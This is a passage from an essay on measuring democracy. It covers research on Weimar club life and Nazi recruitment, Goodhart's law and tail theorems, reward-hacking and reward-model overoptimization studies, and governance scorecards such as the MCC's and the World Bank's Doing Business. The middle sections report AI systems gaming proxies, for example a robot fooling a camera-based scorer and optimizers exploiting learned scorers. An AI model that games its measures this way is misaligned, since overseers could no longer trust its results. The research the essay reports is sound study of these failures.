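Towns with an above-median density of clubs had about 35 new party members per thousand residents over the period, and the others had about 28. City size and the shares of Catholics and industrial workers could distort this comparison, since big cities and places with more Catholics or workers tended to have fewer clubs, and Catholics and workers were also less likely to join the party. After adjusting for these factors, the researchers found that a one-standard-deviation increase in club density was associated with party entry that was 0.25 standard deviations, or at least 15 percent, faster. Comparing only towns within the same state reduced the effect by almost half.

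The pattern held for civic groups such as chess clubs, hiking clubs and animal breeders as well as for military associations. Emil Wissner, a salesman in Marburg, belonged to two gymnastics clubs and joined the Nazis in 1929. He then used his position in the clubs to recruit many new members for the party.

Sociable towns might have differed in some other way that also favored the Nazis. To account for this, Satyanath and colleagues looked at club life in the 1860s, when German gymnasts and singers were mostly liberal nationalists. They re-estimated the effect using only the differences in 1920s club life that could be predicted from differences in the 1860s, and it became two to four times larger. This method assumes that singing and gymnastics in the 1860s affected Nazi recruitment only through later club life. The researchers thought this plausible but urged caution about the result, and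 the estimate was no longer statistically significant when they compared towns within the same state.

They also asked whether the effect depended on political stability, since some German states had the same government for years while coalitions in others kept collapsing. They scored each state's stability by how long its longest-serving government lasted, how long its longest-serving party held office, and how often a party from the main democratic coalition was in power. They treated Prussia separately because it contained about half the towns.

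| Location of towns | Number of towns | Change in Nazi Party entry with one standard deviation more clubs |
|---|---|---|
| Less stable states | 58 | 0.44 standard deviations faster |
| More stable states | 48 | 0.02 slower (not significant) |
| Prussia, which was also stable | 119 | 0.14 faster (not significant) |

The difference between the first two rows is unlikely to be due to chance. But Weimar Germany had fewer than twenty states, so stability may be a proxy for some other difference between them. In the stable states, clubs seem to have made little difference to Nazi recruitment, and the table doesn't show them protecting democracy anywhere. The evidence that clubs do good comes from elsewhere, such as Putnam's research on Italy.

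### Why a better count doesn't solve the problem

The natural fix is to count only clubs that bring different kinds of people together. Putnam had already distinguished the "bridging" ties such clubs create from "bonding" ties within a group. Berman made the distinction central when she returned to her argument in *Uncivil Civil Society* (2021), writing that civil society is likely to help democracy where it crosses a country's divisions and to harm it where it reinforces them.

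Satyanath and colleagues had already tested a version of this. They classified chess clubs, for example, as bridging and gentlemen's clubs as bonding. Nazi recruitment was faster where there were more clubs of either type. The effect of bonding clubs was somewhat larger, but the difference was not statistically significant in most of their comparisons. This counts against a formula that simply rewards bridging clubs. It counts less against Berman's claim, because the researchers classified clubs by type and had no membership lists. A chess club that admitted anyone might still have had only middle-class Protestant members.

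A researcher with membership lists could count how many people from different groups met. That would be a better measure, but the Stahlhelm would still have scored well because it mixed people from different classes and regions. The problem was its members' shared purpose, which a researcher could discover only by reading the manifesto.

Political stability is the wrong condition for deciding whether a measure should give clubs a positive or a negative value. Berman pointed out that growing civic activity in the 1980s hastened the weakening of communist governments in Eastern Europe. A formula that gave clubs a negative value where politics was unstable would have penalized the people who brought those governments down. In Sierra Leone, according to research cited by Satyanath and colleagues, powerful chiefs built up local associations to monitor and control people, so a high count there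 may be a sign of domination.

Berman called associations a "politically neutral multiplier", meaning that they make collective action easier, whatever its aim. Whether more of them would be good for a country depends on whether its government deserves to survive and what its opponents would replace it with. The first is the question about the right to rule that a survey couldn't settle. Putting legitimacy and civic vitality into the same objective would therefore not let one measure correct the other, because someone must judge the government before they can interpret the number of clubs.

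Volunteering raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Berman quoted a neighborhood activist in Washington, DC, who said in 1996 that volunteering was growing as city services declined. Measured by volunteer hours, civic vitality would have improved, even though residents were partly making up for the decline in services.

### What remains to judge

Researchers can count turnout, tax receipts, violent protests and survey answers. They can also ask experts about censorship and intimidation, and use the results to decide how far to trust a survey, though these ratings have the same problems of strictness and comparability as all expert ratings. Egypt's 8.64 would then come with a warning, but correcting the score would be harder, because nobody knows what Egyptians would have said with a free press and no fear of the police. Even an accurate measure of what free and informed citizens believe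 would not show whether the state respects the rights of a minority that most of them dislike.

For civic vitality, researchers can count clubs, members, volunteer hours and, with enough data, friendships across class or religion. They can also record whether the state lets people organize. But they have to judge what an association is for and whether its aims are compatible with other people's rights. People who share a definition of democracy may still disagree about a militant union or a religious movement that runs clinics. Berman thought the classes and medical services provided by militant Islamist movements revealed little about how those movements would govern, and were better evidence that the existing government had failed to provide such services.

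## When a measure survives being maximized

Pushing a democracy score ever higher might keep improving democracy, stop making a difference, or do harm. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out some of the conditions for each outcome. The score's average accuracy matters less than how large its rare, extreme errors are and what it leaves out.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant separate Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, all of which could affect a democracy score.

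*Regressional* failure occurs because every score contains some error, and the highest-scoring option usually ranks first partly because the error raised its score. If a system ranks 1,000 reforms by the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) score it predicts for each, the top reform will probably turn out somewhat worse than predicted, though it may still be a good one.

*Extremal* failure happens when optimization reaches cases outside the range in which people observed the link between the score and the goal. Election scores have been a fair guide to press freedom, but they would be a poor one in a country with faultless vote counting and total censorship.

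In *causal* failure, the score and the good have gone together, but raising the score doesn't increase the good. Incumbents who rig elections should lose less often, so Little and Meng counted how often ruling parties lose. A system could raise that count by secretly sabotaging whichever party held office, which would make elections less fair.

*Adversarial* failure involves others with their own aims, such as a government that plants favorable reports where a rater's analysts will read them.

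*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, describes regressional failure as apparently the easiest to beat, because one can use Bayes' theorem to discount a high score in advance. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as the search intensifies. But regressional error is easy to discount only if its distribution is convenient.

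### How much of a high score is real

Let *V* be the true value of an option, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across options. Let *E* be the error and *U* = *V* + *E* the score. In the simplest case, *V* and *E* are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve.

If an option scores 4 and its true value is *v*, its error must be 4 − *v*. The relative probability of that combination is

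exp(−*v*²/2) × exp(−(4 − *v*)²/2) = exp(−4) × exp(−(*v* − 2)²)

This is symmetrical around *v* = 2, so the expected true value is 2. Half the score is luck, but an option with a true value of 2 is still better than about 98 percent of the alternatives. The same calculation gives an expected true value of *U*/2 for any score *U*, so further search always helps.

Suppose only the shape of the error distribution changes. *E* now has the density 2/(π(1 + *e*²)²), with the same mean and variance as before but *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common. An error above 4 occurs about once in 320 options, compared with once in 32,000 under the bell curve.

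| Score *U* | Expected *V* with normal errors | Expected *V* with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With normal errors, the most likely way to score 10 is a true value of 5 and an error of 5, because a true value of 10 or an error of 10 would be far rarer. With heavy-tailed errors, one very large error is much more likely than a true value of 5. At very high scores, an error of *U* is almost as likely as an error of *U* − 1 or *U* + 1, so we learn almost nothing about *V* from the score, and the expected value of *V* falls back toward its average of 0.

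The more options a system searches, the further down the table it gets. In both cases, about one option in 60 scores above 3, so a system that compares 60 options does about equally well with either kind of error. If it compares a million, the best score with normal errors will be around 6.7, with an expected true value of about 3.4. With heavy-tailed errors, the best score will be around 60, with an expected true value of about 0.07.

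The correlation between *U* and *V* is 0.71 in both cases, so a researcher who validated the score by its correlation with the truth could not tell which kind of error it had.

### Theorems about tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved more general versions of this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They studied how the link between the score and the true value changes among the top-scoring options as selection becomes stricter. All the results in this table assume that *V* and *E* are independent.

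| True value | Error | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Expected *V* levels off |
| Normal | Normal | Correlation at the top shrinks toward zero, very slowly |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | Expected *V* rises, then falls back to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a sufficiently thinner tail than *V* | Score remains an excellent guide |
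| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail than *V* | Correlation at the top becomes negative |

They call it the *weak* form of Goodhart's law when further optimization is useless and the *strong* form when it is harmful.

Their rough thresholds depend heavily on the tails of the distributions. For a score with a 0.99 correlation with the truth and power-law errors, they warn that selecting anything stricter than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. With normal errors and the same correlation, their formula implies that the score stays informative until selection reaches about one option in 50 billion. Harm from power-law errors can also start later, at about one option in four million in one example where the true value had a heavy tail too.

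Even if the EDI correlated with the truth as closely as it does with its alternative formulas, that alone would not make it safe to maximize.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case drops the assumption of independence. They constructed errors that average zero and have the same variance at every level of *V*, but whose tails are thickest where *V* is lowest. Strict selection then favors the worst options, because they are the most likely to have a huge error in their favor, and the expected value falls without limit. Experts disagree most about poorer and less democratic countries, which points toward this worst case. But disagreement isn't the same as error, and it is weak evidence of how common the largest errors are.

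Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, looked more closely at dependence between *V* and *E*. If the two are jointly normal and *V* varies more than *E*, the expected true value keeps growing as selection gets stricter, whether they are positively or negatively correlated. But the correlation between score and true value among the highest-scoring options fades to zero. They call this combination *benign* because the score becomes less informative without causing selection to favor worse options.

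In their other example, *V* cannot fall below zero, and large errors occur mostly when *V* is low. A political version would be a government that jails reporters and also hides its abuses from the raters. As the score rises, the expected true value falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call only this outcome "strong", a stricter use of the word than in the 2024 paper. In this example, thinner tails make the decline faster. If *s* is a number that is larger for thinner tails, doubling the minimum score divides the expected value by about 2^(*s*−1), which is 4 when *s* is 3 and 16 when *s* is 5. Thin tails therefore don't guarantee safety if the errors depend on the true value.

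A system can also produce such errors by changing the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a content recommender whose designers underestimated how much past content shapes a user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, measured and true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The setting with the highest measured satisfaction had a true satisfaction of 986, while the highest available was 56,539. They don't offer the simulation as compelling evidence about real recommenders, but a system that shapes citizens' opinions and is then scored on surveys of those opinions would have the same kind of feedback.

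### What the score leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, considered a different flaw, in which the score is accurate about everything it covers but covers too little. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that all draw on the same limited resources, but the score includes only some of these attributes. If the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because otherwise the system could raise the score by moving resources from an omitted attribute to an included one.

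That final state need not be bad overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that it will be worse than any chosen level under two main conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is generally true when each attribute brings diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to bring the overall outcome below the chosen level.

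The EDI leaves out judicial constraints on the executive, which V-Dem counts in the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI). Suppose a country has 100 trained lawyers, who can work either for the election commission or in the courts that review the government's actions. With *x* lawyers at the commission, the quality of elections is √*x*, and the quality of judicial review is √(100 − *x*). Citizens value the sum of the two, but the system's measure includes only the first.

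| Lawyers at the commission | Lawyers in the courts | Quality of elections | Value to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The first 30 transfers make the country better off, so an early evaluation would find that the system was working. The next 30 undo the gain. The system then empties the courts, because each transfer still improves elections slightly.

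This example assumes that the courts do nothing for elections. Real courts hear election disputes, which gives a system some reason to keep them. If judicial review contributed half as much to the EDI as it does to citizens' welfare, the system would leave 20 lawyers in the courts, and citizens would end up exactly as well off as at the start. The example also assumes a shared budget, which isn't always realistic. A government that stops censoring newspapers saves money, which it can spend on better courts. The theorem is most relevant where staff, funds or parliamentary time are scarce.

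Maximizing the LDI instead would protect the courts, but not what it omits, such as citizens' participation between elections. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result holds for any proxy that omits at least one attribute people care about.

### Why unhackable proxies are rare

We might at least want an imperfect proxy never to reward making things worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise. In the paper, a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a *reward function* assigns the numbers that a system tries to accumulate. A proxy is *hackable* if it ranks one policy above another when the true reward ranks them in the opposite order.

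Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the robot gets a reward only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy is hackable. If it gets equal rewards for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because a plan with a higher reward never cleans fewer rooms than a plan with a lower one.

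That depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. Suppose it can also clean each room with some probability. Cleaning the attic one day in ten then earns more than cleaning the kitchen every day, although the owner much prefers the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the system can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a small region of the available policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same reward.

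A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Two sums with different weights increase in different directions, so some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other. For example, if people give a free press and independent courts a weight of 1 each, but an index gives the press 1 and the courts 0.9, then a gain of 0.95 for the press and a loss of 1 for the courts raises the index by 0.05 and lowers the true value by 0.05.

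Almost everything a government does comes in degrees, including budgets, staffing and how often it enforces a law. A system that makes such choices has a rich set of policies, so any imperfect democracy index will be hackable.

But Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It treats the loss of 0.05 in the last example the same as the end of free elections, and it counts reversals that an optimizer would be very unlikely to come across. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. In an earlier experiment they cite, optimizing deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

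When a system has only a finite list of policies, interesting unhackable proxies always exist, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) identified and excluded. This doesn't show that any particular index is one of them, but a parliament with five draft bills could check this by comparing every pair. The paper also extends the theory to systems that plan with an imperfect model of the world. When policies can vary freely, two models that rank them differently will almost always reverse the order of some pair. Even a perfect democracy index would therefore not be enough, because the system could choose a plan that leads to democracy only in its own faulty forecast. For finite lists, the paper found no general guarantee for world models like the one for proxies.

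### Scorers that learn from examples

Many developers train a model on human judgments and use it as the scorer instead of writing a formula. They could do the same with V-Dem's ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested the effect of optimizing a language model against such a scorer. The researchers used a "gold standard" scorer in place of the truth and trained proxy scorers to imitate it. As the language model was optimized against a proxy, its gold-standard score rose and then fell. The effect was milder when the proxy was larger or had more training data, according to a summary in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023).

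Learned scorers reward whatever correlates with quality in their training data. If informative answers tend to be long, a scorer may learn to reward length, and the optimizer will then produce long answers that are no better. A scorer trained on country reports might similarly learn to associate genuine reforms with a lot of paperwork, and a system could then score well by producing the paperwork without the reforms.

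Failures can be worse when the optimizer manipulates the scorer. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled the scorer by placing itself between the object and the camera. The 2022 scaling experiments left out deliberate manipulation because the models were too weak for it. The paper warns that its scaling laws may break down once models are capable enough, so they are a poor basis for predicting what today's much stronger systems would do to a democracy scorer.

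### Limits on optimization

The simplest precaution is to search less. In the heavy-tailed example, the best of 60 options is a good choice, while the best of a million is barely better than average. A developer who didn't know how the errors were distributed could stop at 60. That would lose little if the errors were heavy-tailed, but more than half the available gain if they were normal.

Karwowski and colleagues studied a similar limit, which is to stop training early. They generated many small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent must cross, and paired each true reward with proxies at various distances from it. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimized the proxy harder. Their stopping rule prevented the fall but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average. When to stop depends on how far the proxy is from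 the true reward, which they measure as the angle between the two. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the distance between a democracy index and democracy.

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how unusual the chosen action can be. It starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as reforms that human officials might plausibly propose, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* instead of taking the best one. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor. If one ordinary reform in 100,000 would be disastrous, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a disastrous one. This limit holds whatever the errors in the measure look like, which is a major advantage over rules that require knowledge of how extreme errors are distributed.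 But its safety depends on which actions count as ordinary, and in many countries those would include some abuses. The small risks also add up if the system acts thousands of times.

People can also change the proxy as they go. In the lawyers example, they could tell the system to stop when the commission and the courts had 50 each. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that regular updates can guarantee improvement if the proxy always covers the attributes that matter most at the time, the system doesn't waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for people to react. The long publication delay of V-Dem's indices makes the last condition hard to meet. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a narrower guarantee for a proxy that people have corrected. It compares only the best policy under the current proxy with a reference policy. This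 avoids the impossibility result for rich policy sets but gives no assurance about other policies.

### Locating the breaking point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, October 2025) argues that nobody can predict where optimization turns harmful. A developer's real goal is too vague to write as a formula, so any formal objective will differ from it. Whether optimization is safe depends on the tails of that difference's distribution, which nobody can calculate without a formula for the goal. The paper concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization, and calls the strong form of Goodhart's law a "plausible default".

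The argument is persuasive about what developers can't know, and it is probably right for democracy, since no one can compute the true value of a political system and subtract it from the index. The claim about the default is much weaker. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover only specific families of distributions. Not knowing the tails gives no reason to think they are heavy. They also argue that the difference can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained, which is plausible but unproven. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, about four out of five cases showed no fall, although those environments were far simpler than a country.

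People who judge the results independently of the score may notice when the measure breaks down, even if no one could predict the point in advance. They may see, for example, that the courts are emptying while the index rises. This works for slow, reversible damage but fails for sudden or permanent damage. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early to leave a safety margin, but choosing a margin requires at least a rough idea of where the danger starts.

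### What nobody knows about the errors

To apply any of the tail theorems to a democracy index, a developer would need to know how true democratic value varies among the plans open to the system, how common very large errors are, and whether those errors tend to inflate the scores of bad outcomes. The distribution of democratic value across countries can't replace this information, because the system chooses among plans. The theorems also fit the unbounded scales that V-Dem first estimates better than the 0-to-1 scale it converts them to, which has no infinite tail. The loss on the published scale is finite, but it could still be as large as the difference between a democracy and a dictatorship.

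V-Dem's measurement model assumes that each expert's errors are normally distributed. That assumption isn't evidence about extreme errors, and it doesn't cover mistakes that all the experts share. Even if we knew the error in each of the roughly 25,000 country-year observations in the LDI data, we couldn't tell how often one-in-a-million errors occur, particularly since most countries change little from one year to the next.

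The observations also come from ordinary politics, where governments may have tried to raise their scores but none has searched through a million plans for the one that scores highest.

Researchers could gather some of the missing evidence without experimenting on a country. A system could write thousands of descriptions of invented countries, similar to V-Dem's anchoring vignettes, to get the highest score it can from an automated rater. Independent experts could then judge how democratic the countries in the top-scoring descriptions are. This would reveal some of the rater's largest errors, but not whether a real government that followed such a description would end up resembling it.

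## What happened when governance scores became targets

Governments have tried to raise their governance scores for more than twenty years, because aid, investment and prestige can depend on them. The record includes real reforms, altered data and much effort with no visible result.

### Aid with a pass mark

The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government agency, has offered grants called compacts to poorer countries since 2004. To qualify, a country has to pass a yearly scorecard built from other organizations' data. The MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes the scorecard's indicators as proxies for policies linked to economic growth, "not goals in themselves". But a compact can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a government that wants one has good reason to treat the indicators as goals.

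Under the MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), a country passed most indicators by scoring above the median for its income group. Missing any of what the agency called "hard hurdles" meant failing the whole scorecard. The agency has since changed these rules.

| Requirement | Fiscal year 2025 | Fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators passed | 10 of 20, with at least one in each of three categories | 11 of 22 |
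| Political hurdle | Political Rights or Civil Liberties | Personal Freedom |
| Corruption hurdle | Control of Corruption | Control of Corruption or Government Accountability |

The pass marks are fixed at 25 out of 60 for Personal Freedom and 17 out of 40 for Government Accountability. Since a country gains nothing on the scorecard by exceeding them, they work as minimum requirements rather than objectives. The median tests are less predictable. A country can improve its score and still fail because its peers improved more, as a former US ambassador to Côte d'Ivoire points out in the Atlantic Council's *The 'MCC Effect' is real. The Trump administration must not overlook it*. It can also pass without reforming if its peers get worse.

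Six of the scorecard's 22 indicators cover governance, and a country can fail four of those six and still pass by doing well on others, such as trade policy and health spending. But the agency's board also considers whether a country performs much worse in one category than overall, and it can reject a country that passes.

The agency has also changed what the political scores measure. In 2008 the MCC listed Freedom House as the source for political rights and civil liberties. In the guide to the 2026 indicators, MCC (2025) gives different sources. Personal Freedom is now a rescaled World Bank indicator that draws on up to 22 sources per country. Government Accountability averages two scores, one for bribery risk from TRACE, an anti-bribery association, and one for political conditions from the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a German foundation's expert assessment. If *T* is the bribery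 risk from 0 to 100 and *B* is the political score from 0 to 10, the formula is approximately

Government Accountability = ½(49.78 − 0.525*T*) + ½(5.483*B* − 11.50)

The agency chose these constants to put both scores on the old scale, so it could keep the old pass mark of 17. Under this formula, a drop of about 10 points in bribery risk offsets a one-point loss in political conditions. A country with a political score of 3 out of 10 still passes if its bribery risk is below about 39. By contrast, only one of the ten questions in Freedom House's political rights score is about corruption.

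Honduras passed the 2026 scorecard only because the hurdles changed. Infobae's *Honduras vuelve a ser candidata a la Cuenta del Milenio* (2026) reports that it was at the 24th percentile for control of corruption. That would have failed it under the 2025 rules, but Government Accountability now counts as an alternative. Devex's *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* described the changes as loosening key criteria, notably on corruption.

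In November 2026 Honduras's finance minister called the next scorecard "greener" than in other years, according to La Prensa's *Honduras aprueba la mitad de los indicadores de la Cuenta del Milenio*. Infobae's *Honduras aprueba 14 de 22 indicadores de la Cuenta del Milenio* (2026) reported that the country had passed 14 of the 22 indicators. It had passed the same number the year before.

### Whether the scorecard changed policy

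The agency's supporters claim an "MCC effect", in which governments reform in order to qualify for aid. Johnson and Zajonc (2006) made the first systematic attempt to test this in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?*. They used cut-offs in the agency's rules, and patterns of reform before and after its creation, to separate the effect of the incentive from wider trends. Countries just above and just below a cut-off should be similar except in their chance of receiving aid.

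Candidate countries reformed about 25 percent more indicators after the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) was announced than before, according to a study summarized by the US aid agency's inspector general, USAID OIG (2018). The researchers did not consider the result conclusive, because they had little data and the MCC was very new.

Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher (2012), in *Does conditionality work?*, focused on corruption. They used a triple-difference design, which compares changes over time in countries with more and less reason to respond, then uses a further comparison to remove trends that would have separated those groups anyway. They found a strong effect immediately after the announcement, before the agency had paid out much money. The effect weakened as governments became less sure when aid would arrive and how much they would get.

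They had grounds for doubt. By early 2010 the agency had signed only about 20 compacts, and its budget had stayed well below the $5 billion a year originally proposed, according to a VoxEU column on the study. The estimate also depended on which countries the researchers expected to respond, and the effect was considerably weaker when they included every candidate country below the median.

Both studies measured reform by changes in the indicators, so real reform and a successful effort to impress the raters would look the same in their data.

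For *Does the "MCC Effect" Exist?*, Parks and Rice (2013) surveyed people who had seen the process from inside. The survey reached 640 officials and others in low- and middle-income countries, according to AidData, the research group behind it. Ninety-two percent said that the eligibility criteria had affected reform in their country, a figure the MCC often cites. Respondents reported a strong influence on fiscal policy, business registration and control of corruption, but Devex noted that the influence was substantially weaker for democratic rights. A likely reason is that a government can simplify business registration without risking its hold on power, while a fairer election might remove it from office.

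People who work with the agency may overrate its influence. A later AidData survey, sent to more than 40,000 officials, donor staff and members of civil society, compared many kinds of outside assessment. The Center for Global Development (2015) reported that the survey found the MCC's eligibility process not very influential. The same think tank had earlier suggested that the agency weakened the incentive it offered by saying little about why it passed over some countries with good scores, since governments can't respond well to a reward if they don't know what earns it.

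Côte d'Ivoire is one of the better cases for the scorecard. When President Alassane Ouattara took office in 2011, the country was far from passing. He made passing a priority, and within a few years the country passed and then won a compact that grew to more than $536 million, according to the former ambassador's article for the Atlantic Council. It failed again when it moved into a richer, more competitive income group, but soon recovered. Ouattara, a former senior official of the International Monetary Fund, wanted foreign investment anyway, so he might have made many of the same reforms without the MCC. Despite the country's good governance scores, he ran in 2020, with the compact under way, for a third term that his opponents considered unconstitutional.

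The Millennium Challenge Corporation nearly closed in 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, told it to end its agreements and dismiss its staff, according to CSIS's *Preserve the Dealmaking Capability of the Millennium Challenge Corporation*. The agency survived, but Devex's *Millennium Challenge Corporation will survive, but many programs might not* reported that more than half of its programs faced cancellation.

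The MCC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $609 million, down from $830 million the year before, and says the agency has added an "America First lens" to country selection. The board's 2025 list of other matters to consider included democratic and human rights and the views of civil society. The 2026 list replaced these with matters such as supply chains and opportunities for US investors, though it kept corruption and the rule of law. The agency is studying whether a program in Liberia would bring returns for the United States by supporting the country's critical minerals sector. Liberia passed 12 of the 22 indicators, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Passes MCC 2026 Scorecard* (2026), but a government seeking a grant now has reason to work on its mining policy as well as its scores.

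### Doing Business

The MCC long took its business start-up indicator from Doing Business, a yearly World Bank report that ranked 190 economies by how easily a small firm could complete tasks such as registering, getting permits and paying taxes. The report covered business regulation rather than democracy, but it is probably the best-documented case of pressure on a governance score, because the Bank investigated itself.

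Many governments tried to climb the ranking. The head of the MCC told The Foreign Service Journal (2013) that Georgia rose from 120th to 18th in the world for ease of investment as it cut excess regulation. India rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition of Doing Business to 63rd in the 2020 edition, after Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a goal of reaching the top 50. In very large countries the Bank scored only the two main business cities, which for India were Delhi and Mumbai. India could therefore raise its score through reforms in those two cities, even if nothing changed for firms in Chennai or Kolkata.

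Doing Business mostly recorded how long procedures took under the law. Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett, in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), compared these times with those firms reported in the World Bank's own surveys and found that they were a poor guide to firms' experience. Where the state enforces rules weakly, firms make deals with officials, and some get permits much faster than others. A government could shorten the legal procedure and rise in the ranking without changing much for firms that already avoided it.

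In August 2020 the World Bank suspended its *Doing Business* report because of irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. Its review that December identified four affected countries. China should have ranked 85th instead of 78th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have ranked 63rd instead of 62nd, and Azerbaijan 28th instead of 34th. The United Arab Emirates stayed at 16th after the correction.

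The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank's board and reported in September 2021. In 2017 the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments and wanted China's support. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking, and a draft of the next report showed China falling from 78th to 85th. According to WilmerHale, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, pressed the team to find a better result, and later its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, did too. Staff considered several options, including adding data from Hong Kong, and eventually changed some of China's answers on starting a business, credit and taxes, which kept China at 78th. Georgieva rejected the findings about her. By then she was managing director of the IMF, whose board reviewed the matter and kept her in the post.

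WilmerHale also found that staff working on the 2020 edition changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it would replace Jordan as the most improved country. Neither China nor Saudi Arabia had to change a regulation to benefit, because the Bank's own staff changed the data. The Bank had reasons to please the governments it rated, since they were its shareholders and sometimes paid it for advice on reform.

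Bank staff told a panel of outside academics reviewing the method in 2021 that governments had also pressured local contributors, such as lawyers, over their answers. The Bank closed Doing Business that September. Its replacement, Business Ready, first appeared in 2024 and also uses surveys of firms, which should make it harder to score well through legal changes alone.

### India and the raters

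A government that can't influence a rater from within can attack the rater's credibility. In March 2021 Freedom House lowered India from free to partly free, and V-Dem reclassified it as an electoral autocracy, a regime that holds elections without the freedoms that make them fair. India's government published a detailed rebuttal of the Freedom House report. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed the raters as self-appointed custodians of the world who made up their own rules.

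Some of the government's objections deserve an answer. It pointed out that rival parties governed many Indian states after winning elections run by an independent commission. This is good evidence that votes still counted, but weaker evidence about the press and civil society, where V-Dem also found decline. It also argued that the states are responsible for policing, so the national government was not to blame for every arrest. That matters for deciding who is responsible, but Freedom House rates the freedom people actually have, whichever level of government restricts it.

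Sanyal and Arora, two of the prime minister's economic advisers, made a stronger complaint in their working paper. They objected that a few unnamed experts decide the scores, and that the ratings put India at about the same level as during the Emergency of the 1970s, when Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents, censored the press and postponed elections. The comparison looks odd. It could mean that the experts have become stricter, or that India lost ground on different indicators in the two periods but reached similar totals. Readers can check the indicators to see which failings produced each total.

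Sanyal and Arora recommended that India ask the World Bank to demand more transparency from the raters whose data it uses. They also wanted independent Indian think tanks to rate the world's countries. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank that works closely with the government, was preparing a democracy index. More raters would be welcome, since the existing ones come from a few Western countries and differ widely. But for a government that helps design the index, choosing a definition that suits it is much easier than changing how it treats journalists.

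Nothing in the public record suggests that the dispute made India more democratic. It may have done some harm, if the V-Dem director is right that Indian scholars were harassed.

### Looking democratic

Some autocracies adopt features that raters and donors like to see. Elin Bjarnegård and Pär Zetterberg, in *How Autocrats Weaponize Women's Rights* (2022), call one version of this "genderwashing", in which a regime takes credit for progress on gender equality and so draws attention away from its abuses. Rwanda reserves 30 percent of parliamentary seats for women, and women hold more than 60 percent of the lower house, a larger share than in almost any democracy. Yet President Paul Kagame won about 99 percent of the vote in both 2017 and 2024.

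Electing more women to parliament can raise a country's democracy score directly. One of the nine political participation questions in the EIU's Democracy Index is about women in parliament, and a country gets full marks if women hold more than 20 percent of the seats. Going from no marks to full marks adds about 1.1 points to the participation score. The index averages five such scores, so the total rises by about 0.22, slightly more than the United States lost in 2025. A ruling party that chooses all the candidates can make this gain in one election without giving up any power.

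A quota still benefits women who would otherwise have no chance of a seat, and the presence of women in parliament may change which laws it passes. Their presence becomes misleading when a reader treats it as evidence of something else, such as whether voters can remove the government. Bush and Zetterberg tested this in survey experiments in the United States and Sweden, and found that people rated an undemocratic country as more democratic when it had more women in parliament. The effect on raters is probably smaller, because they know far more about the countries they score than survey respondents usually do.

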